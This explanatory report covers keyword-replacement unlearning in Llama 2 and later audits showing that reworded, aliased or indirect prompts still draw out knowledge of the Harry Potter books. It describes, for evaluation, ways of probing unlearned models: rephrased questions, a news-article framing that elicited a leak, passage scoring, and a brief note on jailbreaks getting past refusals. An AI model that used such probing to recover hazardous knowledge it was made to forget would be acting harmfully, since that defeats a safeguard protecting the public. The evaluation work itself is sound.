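# Keyword-replacement unlearning in language models and why reworded questions defeat it

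## What does it mean for a language model to forget something?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developers had never trained it on certain data. Keyword-replacement unlearning is one way to attempt this with a large language model. Developers replace a subject's distinctive names and phrases with generic ones and train the model on the resulting text. Two Microsoft researchers, Eldan and Russinovich, introduced the method in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They applied it to Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, and reported that they had effectively erased its ability to recall the Harry Potter books. Other researchers then found that a model that fails a question in one wording may well answer it in another. Explaining how this can happen requires some technical background and a stricter definition of forgetting than the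 everyday one.

### How a model completes a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, giving token $i$ with logit $z_i$ the probability $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

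Penalising one right answer tends to promote the next one, as Eldan and Russinovich point out using the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The original Llama 2 gives nearly all the probability for the next token to "Ron" or "Hermione". In a simplified example with invented numbers and only three candidates, logits of 9 for "Ron", 8 for "Hermione" and 3 for "a" become probabilities of 73%, 27% and about 0.2% after softmax. Lowering the logit for "Ron" to 3 raises the probability of "Hermione" to almost 99%. The top answer changes, but the model still completes the sentence from the novels.

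Training sets the logits by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it. For each token of the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this loss. Pretraining does this over a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the process from the pretrained model on a much smaller set of text, and it can change predictions quickly. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero within 120 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. When their final model completed the sentence about the two best friends, it said they were a talking cat and a dragon.

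### Why developers want it, and why they don't simply retrain

Copyright is one motive for making a model forget. Models can reproduce passages from books and articles, and publishers have sued over it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Personal data is another motive. Models do leak such data, and Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand that their data be erased under certain conditions. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, cite the chatbot Iruda, which became the subject of a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers.

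Developers may also want a model to forget knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They usually train models to refuse requests for it, but users can often get round a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer in principle, because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks, but their argument holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

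The most thorough solution would be to delete the unwanted data and retrain the model from scratch. Pretraining the smallest Llama 2 model took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the processors used for training), while Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning took about one GPU-hour. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) also point out in *MUSE* that the GDPR gives a company 30 days to act on each request, so two requests made a month apart could require two full retrainings. It may also be unclear what to delete, since a model can learn one fact about a famous person from many documents.

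### The standard: a model that never had the data

The formal definition divides the training data $D$ into a forget set $F$, which the model should forget, and a retain set $R$, which it should retain. The standard for true forgetting is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on $R$ alone.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two grades of success. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights, and the comparison has to be between distributions of possible models. Exact unlearning requires the distribution of unlearned models to equal the distribution of retrained ones. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distance between them stay below some tolerance $\tau$:

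$$\text{Dist}(\text{unlearned}, \text{retrained}) \le \tau$$

Researchers may measure that distance on the weights or on the model's behaviour over a set of prompts. None of the methods below aims for more than approximate unlearning, and most have no proof that they achieve any particular $\tau$.

A retrained model can still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. If the forget set is the seven Harry Potter novels and the retain set includes fan-written encyclopedia pages about them, the retrained model could still name Ron Weasley, and it should. Even without those pages, it would sometimes guess right. A lower score on the forget set is therefore not always better. Yoon and colleagues note that a model that refuses every question may score zero on the forget set while moving further from the retrained model.

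They would reserve the word "unlearning" for attempts to match the retrained model, and they classify the Harry Potter method as knowledge editing because it overwrites behaviour instead of removing the data's influence. Most of the field uses the word more loosely, and the stricter definition seems unlikely to be adopted. But comparison with the retrained model is the right test for any claim that a model has forgotten something.

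### Methods that later comparisons use

**Gradient ascent** reverses normal training by increasing the loss on chosen passages. Jang and colleagues, who brought it to language models, fine-tuned a model this way so that it gave those passages lower probability. The objective has no built-in stopping point, and a long enough run can make the model produce gibberish.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** puts a floor under that process. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat each item of the forget set as an example of dispreferred output and minimise

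$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives to the item, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that it gave before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As $\pi$ shrinks, the expression flattens out towards zero and the push on that item fades. Gradient ascent minimises $\log \pi$, which has no bottom.

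**Refusal tuning** trains the model to answer questions about the subject with "I don't know" or a variant. The model learns a new reply to a type of question, but the training isn't designed to remove the old one.

**Editing internal representations** means changing activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Li and colleagues' version pushes the activations away from their original values when the model processes hazardous text and keeps them near those values on harmless text. They called the method CUT, but later papers use the name RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning).

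Developers often add a term to the objective that rewards good performance on the retain set. Without it, forgetting spills over into everything nearby.

### Test sets and measures

Four collections of questions recur in this literature.

- **TOFU**, from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget a few.
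- **RWKU**, from Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, asks about 200 real famous people, with 13,131 questions and prompts that probe for what the model should have forgotten.
- **WMDP** is Li and colleagues' set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.
- **MUSE** uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores a model on six criteria, from verbatim copying to how well it copes with repeated requests.

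TOFU and MUSE supply a retrained model for comparison. Retraining takes little compute for TOFU because its dataset describes fictional authors who appear only in the fine-tuning data, so it is enough to repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set. RWKU and WMDP have no retrained model for comparison and instead measure how far performance drops.

Most of the scoring uses two measures. One is answer probability, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer when asked the question. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so long answers tend to score low just because of their length. Maini and colleagues correct for this by raising the product to the power of one over the number of tokens. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, which the correction turns back into 0.9.

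ROUGE compares a model's answer with a reference answer. The usual variant, ROUGE-L recall, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. One reference answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The correct reply "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" shares five of its ten words and scores 0.5. A wrong reply that repeated the reference but replaced "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" would score 0.8, so the score can be misleading as a measure of knowledge.

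The two measures can also give different results. Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model starts to write wrong answers while the probability of the right one has not changed.

### Suppression and removal

That illusion is a case of suppression, in which the knowledge stays in the weights and unlearning only keeps it out of the output. Removal takes the knowledge out of the weights. Ren and colleagues sort methods by which of the two their designers intended. They list gradient ascent and NPO under removal, and refusal tuning and redirecting activations under suppression. But they also review findings that many methods meant for removal behave like suppression in practice.

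*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats a model as two parts, a backbone that builds an internal representation of the text and a decoder that turns that representation into output. It gives an upper limit on how much the output reveals about a fact, and changes to the decoder alone can bring that limit close to zero. The lower limit on how much the internal representation still holds about the fact depends only on the backbone. Training can therefore keep a fact out of the output while leaving the model's stored knowledge mostly unchanged.

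Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to the middle of 2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) accept suppression as adequate against ordinary reproduction of copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge they call for true forgetting, which none of the method families they review achieves.

From outside, a single failed answer looks the same in both cases. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles to illustrate the problem. The example doesn't account for Charles having two sons. The fact is shown below in five forms. This report adds the multiple-choice version, modelled on a format in RWKU.

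| Form | Question |
|---|---|
| Direct | Who is the son of Prince Charles? |
| Reworded | Which person is Prince Charles's son? |
| Multiple choice | Who is Prince Charles's son: Andrew, William or Edward? |
| By alias | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? |
| Through a second fact | When is Prince Charles's son's birthday? |

Suppose that unlearning used the direct question and the model now gets it wrong. The model may have lost the link between the two men, learned to refuse that particular sentence, or started ranking "William" just below some other name, as "Ron" slipped below "Hermione". The other four questions help to separate these possibilities. The reworded question tests whether the forgetting depends on the original wording. The multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank "William" above two other names, not to produce it. The alias question removes the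 phrase "Prince Charles", which may trigger the refusal. The birthday question requires the model to use the link between the two men, but the answer need not include "William".

A model that had never been trained on the fact would fail all five questions, apart from lucky guesses, so a model that fails the direct question but passes several of the others still has the fact. Researchers use the term form dependence for forgetting that holds for the wording or format used in unlearning but weakens for others. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) introduces ORT, a test set that checks for form dependence using questions about 200 real people in four formats.

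If a model answers correctly well above the rate of guessing, it still has the knowledge. Wrong answers are weaker evidence, because they can't fully establish that the knowledge is gone. They may not even result from unlearning, since the original model might have got the birthday wrong too. To rule this out, Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 3 answered correctly before unlearning.

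Even if a model fails on all five forms, it may still retain the knowledge. A linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an answer from the model's activations, can test for knowledge that no question brings out. Another test is relearning, the return of forgotten knowledge after a little further training, often on data that does not contain it. A fact that returns this way was probably never fully removed. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, used both tests and six others on the Harry Potter model.

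## How does keyword-replacement unlearning work?

Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Meta's training data, so they could not retrain Llama 2 without the Harry Potter books and copy the retrained model's behaviour. Instead, they tried to estimate which token a model not trained on the books would have predicted at each position in the text. They called this the generic prediction. To estimate it, they used a second model, trained further on the books, and a dictionary that replaces the books' distinctive terms with ordinary ones. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 to predict the estimated tokens instead of the books' own words.

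### The trouble with penalising right answers

Gradient ascent on the text of the books would have been simpler, but Eldan and Russinovich found it unpromising for their purpose. They explain why with two example sentences.

In one example, Harry Potter goes up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is", and the next word is "Harry". A model can get this right without knowing anything about the novels, because the name appears earlier in the sentence. Penalising the answer would make the model worse at completing "my name is" without helping it forget Hogwarts. Most words in a novel can likewise be predicted with only a general grasp of the language.

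In the sentence about Harry's two best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" promotes "Hermione". It would also be slow. When a model assigns probability $p$ to the correct token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit has size $1-p$. At a probability of 99%, the gradient is only 0.01, so the penalty is weakest when the model is most certain.

What the training needs is a replacement for "Ron", a word that would fit the sentence if Harry Potter were a stranger.

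### Finding the book-specific words

Untraining a model on a text is hard, but training it further is easy, so Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on the text they wanted to remove, the Harry Potter books. This reinforced model refers to the books with very little prompting. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing else in the prompt points to Harry Potter.

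Comparing the two models shows which words belong to the books. If the extra training raised a token's logit, the token is probably specific to Harry Potter. If the logit stayed the same or fell, the token is probably generic. The formula turns this into a prediction:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each $v$ is a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The baseline is the original Llama 2. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula lowers the logits of tokens that the extra training raised and leaves the rest alone. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much it lowers them, and Eldan and Russinovich chose 5.

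Suppose the next token after "Harry went back to class, where he saw" could be "Ron", "Hermione" or "a". In this invented example, the baseline model gives them logits of 9, 8 and 3, and the reinforced model gives them 11, 10 and 3. Both names gained 2, so the formula subtracts 10 from each baseline logit, leaving "Ron" at −1 and "Hermione" at −2. Since "a" gained nothing, it stays at 3 and becomes the label.

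However, the formula can strengthen a memory that it should weaken. Suppose the reinforced model, having learned the story better, predicts that Hermione is more likely to be in the classroom, and gives 8.5 to "Ron" and 9.5 to "Hermione". The score for "Ron" has fallen, so the formula leaves it at 9, while "Hermione" drops to 0.5. The label is now "Ron", and its probability after softmax has risen from 73% to more than 99%.

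The formula also fails when the baseline model already gives the answer a high probability. After a prompt that names a main character, the original Llama 2 rates book-specific words as so likely that further training hardly raises their probabilities, so the formula has almost no increase to subtract.

### The dictionary

The other half of the method handles those cases by replacing names from the books with ordinary ones. Llama 2 completes "Harry Potter studies" with words such as "magic", but with an ordinary name in the sentence, it suggests something like art or the sciences. That continuation can then serve as a generic prediction for Harry.

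To do this throughout the books, Eldan and Russinovich gave random passages to GPT-4, a more capable model from OpenAI. They asked it to list each passage's distinctive expressions and to suggest an alternative for each that would still make sense in context. Joining the lists produced a dictionary of about 1,500 anchor terms with their generic translations. Some of the entries are:

| Anchor term | Generic translation |
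|---|---|
| Harry | Jon |
| Quidditch | Skyball |
| Hogwarts | Mystic Academy |
| Felix Felicis | Fortune Elixir |
| house-elves | magic servants |

The translations remove J. K. Rowling's vocabulary, but a translated chapter is still about a boy at a school for magic, so a model that has learned the novels well may identify the story.

The method runs the translated passage through the original Llama 2 and records the model's predictions at each position. It then uses those predictions as labels for the untranslated passage. During fine-tuning, the model reads "Harry" and "Hogwarts" but learns to continue as though it had read "Jon" and "Mystic Academy".

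Eldan and Russinovich considered the shortcut of replacing the model's internal representation of the word "Harry" (its embedding) with that of a name like "Jon". They rejected it because the knowledge would remain in the model under another name. Anyone who knew about the swap could make the same swap in a prompt and translate the reply back. They wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, which requires training the model to produce new continuations for the original names.

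What the model forgets also depends on which terms are replaced. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau. Replacing his name in a document about him, while keeping the town's name, should make the model forget where he was born without forgetting that Rantzau is in Holstein. Gradient ascent on the same document would penalise both facts.

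### Putting the two together

In the full algorithm, the model's predictions on the translated passage take the place of the baseline in the formula:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}})$$

$v_{\text{translated}}$ contains the original Llama 2's logits on the translated passage, and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ contains the reinforced model's logits on the passage as Rowling wrote it. The token with the highest result becomes the label.

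The classroom sentence shows why both halves help. Suppose the logits are those from the case where the formula gave "Ron", and the passage also mentions a scar and a three-headed dog, which are not in the dictionary. Llama 2 might then recognise the story even from the translated text and put "Ron" slightly ahead.

| Invented logits | "Ron" | "Hermione" | "a" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, original text | 9 | 8 | 3 | |
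| Reinforced model, original text | 8.5 | 9.5 | 3 | |
| Original Llama 2, translated text | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | |
| Result with the reinforced model only | 9 | 0.5 | 3 | "Ron" |
| Result with the dictionary only | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | "Ron" |
| Result with both | −12.5 | −23.5 | 4.5 | "a" |

Translation lowers the names' scores enough for the reinforced model's bias toward them to appear as an increase. The formula then subtracts five times that increase.

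### The man who says his name is Jon

Because the model reads the original text but trains on labels from the translated version, the labels can contradict the text. The translated version of "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" begins with "Jon", so Llama 2 predicts that he will introduce himself as Jon. The label for the last word is therefore "Jon", although the input still calls him Harry. Eldan and Russinovich found that training on such labels made the model's completions inconsistent.

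They changed the method so that an anchor term counts towards the loss only the first time it appears in a block of text, so the second "Harry" in the sentence has no effect on training. They also lowered the logits of translations whose anchor terms have already appeared, which makes "Jon" a less likely label later in the block.

Tokenization also complicates the replacement. Llama 2 encodes "Harry" as different tokens depending on whether a space comes before it. "Mystic Academy" may have a different number of tokens from "Hogwarts", so the algorithm has to track which positions in the translation and the original correspond.

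In a sample of the finished training data, the label for "Ron" is "her" in a sentence with Hermione as its object. The label for one occurrence of "Harry" is "Jack", which came from the model, since the dictionary translates "Harry" as "Jon". Where the characters direct their wands somewhere, the label for "wands" is "gaze". In each case the model reads the original text before the label, including all the names, and fine-tuning pushes it away from the continuation those names would normally prompt.

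### Training and results

The forget set contained 2.1 million tokens from the novels and another million from synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. Eldan and Russinovich divided it into blocks of 512 tokens. They trained the reinforced model by making three passes through the set, starting from Meta's seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. They trained the final model from the same starting point, making two passes with the generic labels at a third of the learning rate. About 150 updates were enough. They give the compute used as about one GPU-hour in one place and as half an hour on four GPUs, or two GPU-hours, in another.

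To measure forgetting, the researchers had GPT-4 write 300 prompts from random passages of the books. Some prompts name the characters. Others only hint at the plot, such as a request for a story about a mistreated boy who lives in a cupboard under the stairs and discovers that he has magical powers. GPT-4 also graded the completions for references to the books that the prompt had not already revealed. A completion with a name or detail unique to Harry Potter counted five times as much as one that only shared its themes, and apparent lucky guesses scored zero. GPT-4's grading was inaccurate, so the researchers also checked the final model's completions by hand.

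The Familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Most of the drop came in the first 20 updates, which brought the score to 0.040. A second version of the score uses 30 prompts and adds up the probability that the model gives to book-specific next tokens. It fell from 0.244 to 0.006.

These drops are large, but the scores started low. Eldan and Russinovich don't state the maximum Familiarity score. If it is 1, at most 29% of the prompts led the original Llama 2 to give an explicit detail from the books. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), which reuses the 300 prompts to test whether instructions alone can make a model avoid the subject, scores each response from 0 to 5. On that scale, the share would be below 6%. In either case, most of the prompts drew no explicit detail even before unlearning, so they could show little forgetting afterwards.

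The next-token probabilities give a closer view of how the model changed. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", some of them were:

| Next token | Before | 40 updates | 80 updates | 120 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "magic" | 22.4% | 18.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| "Div" (probably from "Divination") | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "at" | 16.7% | 14.6% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| "the" | 8.6% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 57.4% |
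| "law" | 0% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 2.7% |

The name of one school subject disappeared almost at once, while "magic" took much longer. The published table contains no value between 0 and 0.7%, so a zero there probably means the probability was too small to list.

On other prompts, the model kept more of the original answer. One prompt describes a boy in a Defence Against the Dark Arts class feeling his scar, and stops just before saying where the scar is. The original Llama 2 gives nearly all the probability to the first part of "forehead". After 120 updates, "hand" is most likely at 62% and "forehead" is second at 19%. That 19% may be a remnant of the books or a reasonable guess about where people have scars. Only a model retrained without the books could show which, and Eldan and Russinovich didn't have one.

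They also ran a second experiment on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained on synthetic text. They added the books to its training data and then unlearned them. The unmodified Phi-1.5 had presumably not been trained on the novels, so it could have stood in for a model retrained without them. They describe the results as very similar to those for Llama 2 but give no figures.

The final Llama 2 model makes up answers to questions about the books instead of responding that it doesn't know. When asked who Harry Potter is, it answers that he is a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich attribute this to Llama 2's general tendency to invent answers about unfamiliar people. The training labels also contribute, because they are fluent continuations that would fit a stranger and never include "I don't know".

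### What each half contributes

Eldan and Russinovich tested each half of the method alone. When they used the reinforced model without the dictionary, no choice of settings made the Familiarity score drop "by more than a factor of 0.3". This could mean that the score lost at most 30%, or that it never fell below 30% of its starting value. Even on the second reading, which is more favourable to the method, the score never fell below about 0.087, some twelve times the final model's score. This version failed completely on several basic prompts, including the one about Harry's best friends. One would expect this from the formula's second weakness, since the original Llama 2 is already nearly certain of those names.

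Unlearning with the dictionary but without the reinforced model could match the final model's Familiarity score, but the model lost more of its general ability. The table compares the three models on seven standard tests of reading, science and common sense.

| Test | Original Llama 2 | Full method, 120 updates | Dictionary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 44.0% | 41.4% | 40% |
| ARC-Easy | 74.4% | 72.4% | 70% |
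| BoolQ | 80.7% | 79.6% | 79% |
| HellaSwag | 57.7% | 55.7% | 54% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8% | 32.8% | 33% |
| PIQA | 76.7% | 76.0% | 75% |
| WinoGrande | 66.3% | 65.7% | 61% |

The full method lowers general performance by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for the dictionary alone. So the dictionary accounts for most of the forgetting, and the reinforced model mainly lets the method reach the same Familiarity score with less damage. But because this comparison uses the Familiarity score, it can't show whether the reinforced model also removes knowledge that the score's 300 prompts miss.

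### The authors' own doubts

Eldan and Russinovich report a few leaks of the unlearned content. When asked for famous fictional schools, the final model lists Hogwarts, but it places the school in a "Harry Hex" series and names the wrong author. It also still gives "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents.

They think these leaks reveal nothing that a Wikipedia reader wouldn't know. They suspect this knowledge survived because their forget set did not cover Harry Potter outside the novels, such as the merchandise and the theme park. That doesn't explain "Mudblood" well, since the word appears in the novels. But their broader point is fair if the aim is to match a retrained model, which could have learned both words from an encyclopedia.

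Eldan and Russinovich and Microsoft differ on whether the method should erase what the model learned from Wikipedia. Eldan and Russinovich's forget set included encyclopedia-style entries, and they warn that the method may erase this knowledge as an unwanted side effect, which they expect further fine-tuning to repair. Microsoft presents the same effect as part of the released model's achievement, describing "(almost) all knowledge" of the Harry Potter series as erased, including what Llama 2 had learned from Wikipedia. By Microsoft's standard, unlearning is incomplete if the model can still name Hogwarts.

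Harry Potter may also be an unusually easy subject for this method because the novels are full of invented names for the dictionary to replace. A textbook has fewer, and many of its ideas do not depend on any particular word. Eldan and Russinovich leave open whether their method could remove such ideas. It is also unclear how well the method would work on an obscure text, because GPT-4 already knew Harry Potter when it compiled the dictionary. Their early experiments suggest that GPT-4 can pick out terms without knowing the text beforehand. They also propose finding distinctive phrases by counting how often short sequences of words occur, but they did not test this thoroughly.

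Their most serious doubt is about their evaluation, which mostly tests how the model completes prompts. They acknowledge that a more adversarial approach might extract knowledge these tests miss. They compare checking for forgotten knowledge to jailbreaking, so they published the model and invited others to try to recover what it had lost. One response was *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

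Russinovich's later work, *Obliviate* (2025), has a narrower goal. It adjusts a model's token probabilities so that the model stops reproducing a text word for word but keeps what it has learned about the text's meaning. That would address a complaint about copied passages, but the model is still supposed to answer questions about the text.

### The reduced versions in later comparisons

Many later papers report results for a method called "Who's Harry Potter", but what they test is often only part of the original method. This matters because the method's two halves performed very differently in the original tests.

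UGBench, the test set that Wang and colleagues built to check whether forgetting carries over to related questions, uses only the reinforced model. It computes the new probabilities as

$$p_{\text{unlearned}} = p_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(p_{\text{reinforced}} - p_{\text{original}})$$

with $\alpha = 1$. There is no dictionary and no ReLU, and the subtraction works on probabilities instead of logits. This is close to the half that Eldan and Russinovich found weak, with a much gentler setting.

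The method has almost no effect on facts that the model predicts with high probability. With $\alpha = 1$, the right side of the equation becomes twice the original probability minus the reinforced one. If the original model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, the result can't be lower than 80%, because the reinforced model can't give that token more than 100%. The correct token therefore remains the most likely one.

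As one would expect from this, Wang and colleagues' version of the method did poorly on a direct test of forgetting with 200 of TOFU's questions. It scored 96.8 on ROUGE, the highest and therefore worst score of all the methods they compared, while the retrained model scored 39.6. The method's length-corrected answer probability was 80.7%, against 14.6% for the retrained model.

MUSE uses the same reduced formula, and Wang and colleagues cite it as their precedent for setting $\alpha$ to 1. But Lee and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for MUSE and settled on 4 for the news articles and 256 for the Harry Potter books. At 256, even a slight rise in the reinforced model's probability eliminates a token.

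With that setting, the method almost stopped the model from copying the books. The model's score for continuing passages word for word fell from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3. But its score on questions about the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, while the retrained model scored 28.9. The 95% confidence intervals around 59.4 and 55.7 overlap heavily, so the method may have had no effect on the answers. This is probably because the reinforced model had trained on the text of the novels, which would raise its probabilities for the novels' sentences much more than for answers to questions. The formula can only lower probabilities that this training raised.

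On the news articles, the same method lowered the question score from 63.9 to 21.2, below the retrained model's 33.1. It also lowered the score on articles the model was supposed to remember from 55.2 to 28.3, which means that much of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

MUSE's version also skips the final fine-tuning. It combines the two models' probabilities each time it generates a token and never changes the original model's weights, so by design it suppresses the forget set's content without removing it. Whoever runs the system must also keep the reinforced copy, which has learned the forget set even better than the original model.

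Liu and colleagues tested name replacement without the reinforced model, writing their own code because they couldn't obtain the original. They left out the reinforced model because the original study had found that the dictionary accounts for most of the effect. On TOFU, their reduced version was still statistically distinguishable from the retrained model, as were most of the methods they compared. They then developed an improved version that averages over many replacement names.

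| Version | Reinforced model | Dictionary | Final fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Russinovich | Yes, on logits, $\alpha = 5$ | About 1,500 terms | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, for UGBench | Yes, on probabilities, $\alpha = 1$ | No | None described |
| Lee and colleagues, for MUSE | Yes, on probabilities, $\alpha = 4$ or $256$ | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Names of the subject only | Yes |

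The versions of "Who's Harry Potter" tested on UGBench and MUSE subtract a reinforced model's predictions but don't replace keywords. A poor result on either benchmark is therefore evidence about the subtraction and little evidence about keyword replacement, though it doesn't suggest that the full method would have done well. Tests of the model that Microsoft released are more informative, because Eldan and Russinovich used the dictionary, the reinforced model and the final fine-tuning to make it.

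## Did the Harry Potter model forget Harry Potter?

The model forgot Harry Potter only in part. The released model rarely continues a passage with names and details from the novels, and it scored below the original Llama 2 on that measure in every comparison. But when Lynch and colleagues gave both models trivia questions about the books, the unlearned model did about as well as the original, and it did better on questions that asked for a short written answer.

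### Ten prompts on an iMac

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) ran the smallest of the independent tests. He converted the released model to run on a 2019 iMac, kept the default settings and typed in ten prompts. Some described a character without naming him, and others used the books' vocabulary, such as "muggle", their word for a person without magic. He thought it helped that he had not read Eldan and Russinovich's paper in full, because he would otherwise have assumed that the method had dealt with "muggle" and not tried it.

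| Prompt asked about | Model's answer | Shostack's count |
|---|---|---|
| A boy who lived under the stairs | Timmy, who turns a hidden passage into a playground | Nothing |
| A boy who survived an evil wizard's attack (asked twice) | No output; then Jack, aged 10, on a camping trip | Nothing |
| "Muggle" | Ask a friend who likes the "harry harris series by jasper fforde" | Near miss |
| "Muggle" again | A non-magical person in the Harry Potter books "by Terry Pratchett" | Explicit |
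| "He who shall not be named" | "Voldemar Grunther", from the video game series The Elder Scrolls | Near miss |
| The same phrase, in a shorter request | A villain in the Harry Potter series "by Michael Scott", among other examples | Explicit |
| "Mudblood" (three prompts) | A rare magical creature; a low-level player in Final Fantasy XIV; a slur for people of mixed ancestry | Nothing |

That makes two explicit mentions of Harry Potter and two near misses. They refute the claim that unlearning had effectively erased the model's ability to recall the books, since one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that broad. They are weaker evidence against the description Microsoft published with the model, which warned that users would probably find "a few minor leaks".

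The test can't show how often the model leaks. Even if the prompts had been a random sample, two mentions in ten would fit a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and Shostack chose prompts he expected to cause leaks. He also didn't give them to the original Llama 2, so there is no baseline for how much the model forgot. A model retrained without the books might also know what a muggle is, so knowing the word doesn't by itself show that the unlearning failed.

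Shostack's transcripts are more useful as a warning against relying on a single answer. The two "muggle" prompts differ only by a full stop, yet one answer names Harry Potter and the other doesn't, probably because the model chooses its words partly at random. The "mudblood" prompts show a different problem. The model supplied the word when Eldan and Russinovich gave it the definition, but when Shostack gave it the word, two of its three answers were made up. He left the third out of his count because the prompt had already called the word a slur.

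The clearest leak came later, from a prompt outside the original ten. It described a news article about a British man named Harry Potter who said his name had made his life ridiculous, and it included a question about why the name mattered. The model answered that he shared it with the hero of J. K. Rowling's series, whom it called "The Boy Who Lived". Yet in an example from Microsoft, the model answers the plain question "Who is Harry Potter?" by describing a 25-year-old Australian with diabetes.

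### A search for passages that unlearning had missed

An earlier, more systematic audit used a score from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) that estimates whether a model trained on a given text. The score is the average log probability of the 20% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Text from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely tokens, so its score should be higher.

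Shi and colleagues split the first four Harry Potter novels into about 1,000 passages of 512 words and scored each with both the original and the unlearned model. The two scores were within about 15% of each other for 188 passages, so unlearning had apparently changed little there. They gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each of these passages and generated 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated the continuations' similarity to the real text from 1 to 5, and ten of the 188 passages reached at least 4.

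That is weak evidence of memory, because a model can infer a good deal about what happens next from 200 words of a novel. The answers to questions are stronger evidence. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 questions, and the same comparison of scores picked out 103 as likely failures. On those, the unlearned model's answers contained an average of 23% of the words in GPT-4's reference answers, against 10% on the rest. The model gave correct details it could hardly have guessed, such as that Hagrid's giant spider is called Aragog and that "Accio" is the spell that summons objects.

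Some of the correct answers came with a false source. One answer correctly described "Alohomora" as a spell that unlocks doors, but placed it in a "Magic for Good" series by John G. Hartness. Another correctly described a dragon guarding the vaults at Gringotts, the wizards' bank, but attributed this to a "Harry Roper" series. The "Harry Hex" and "Harry Harris" books in other researchers' transcripts follow the same pattern. The model had lost the title or the author but could still produce facts from the story.

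Shi and colleagues generated 20 answers to each question and printed a selection of correct ones, so their examples show what the model can still produce rather than its typical answers. The average overlap across all 1,000 questions works out to about 11%. They give no question scores for the original Llama 2, so this figure could reflect substantial forgetting, or Llama 2 may never have been good at these questions.

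### Why the same model scored 0.007 and 0.09

Lynch and colleagues compared the two models directly in most of their eight tests. Six of the tests use the Familiarity score. They start from a score of 0.09 for the released model, more than ten times the 0.007 that Eldan and Russinovich published.

They say they use the same scoring as Eldan and Russinovich, and they give its scale. A completion earns 1 point for an explicit detail and 0.2 for a thematic one, and the score is the average over all completions, so the maximum is 1. If Eldan and Russinovich used the same scale, their score of 0.007 amounts to about two explicit details in 300 completions. A score of 0.09 could come from five explicit details and 20 thematic ones in every 100 completions.

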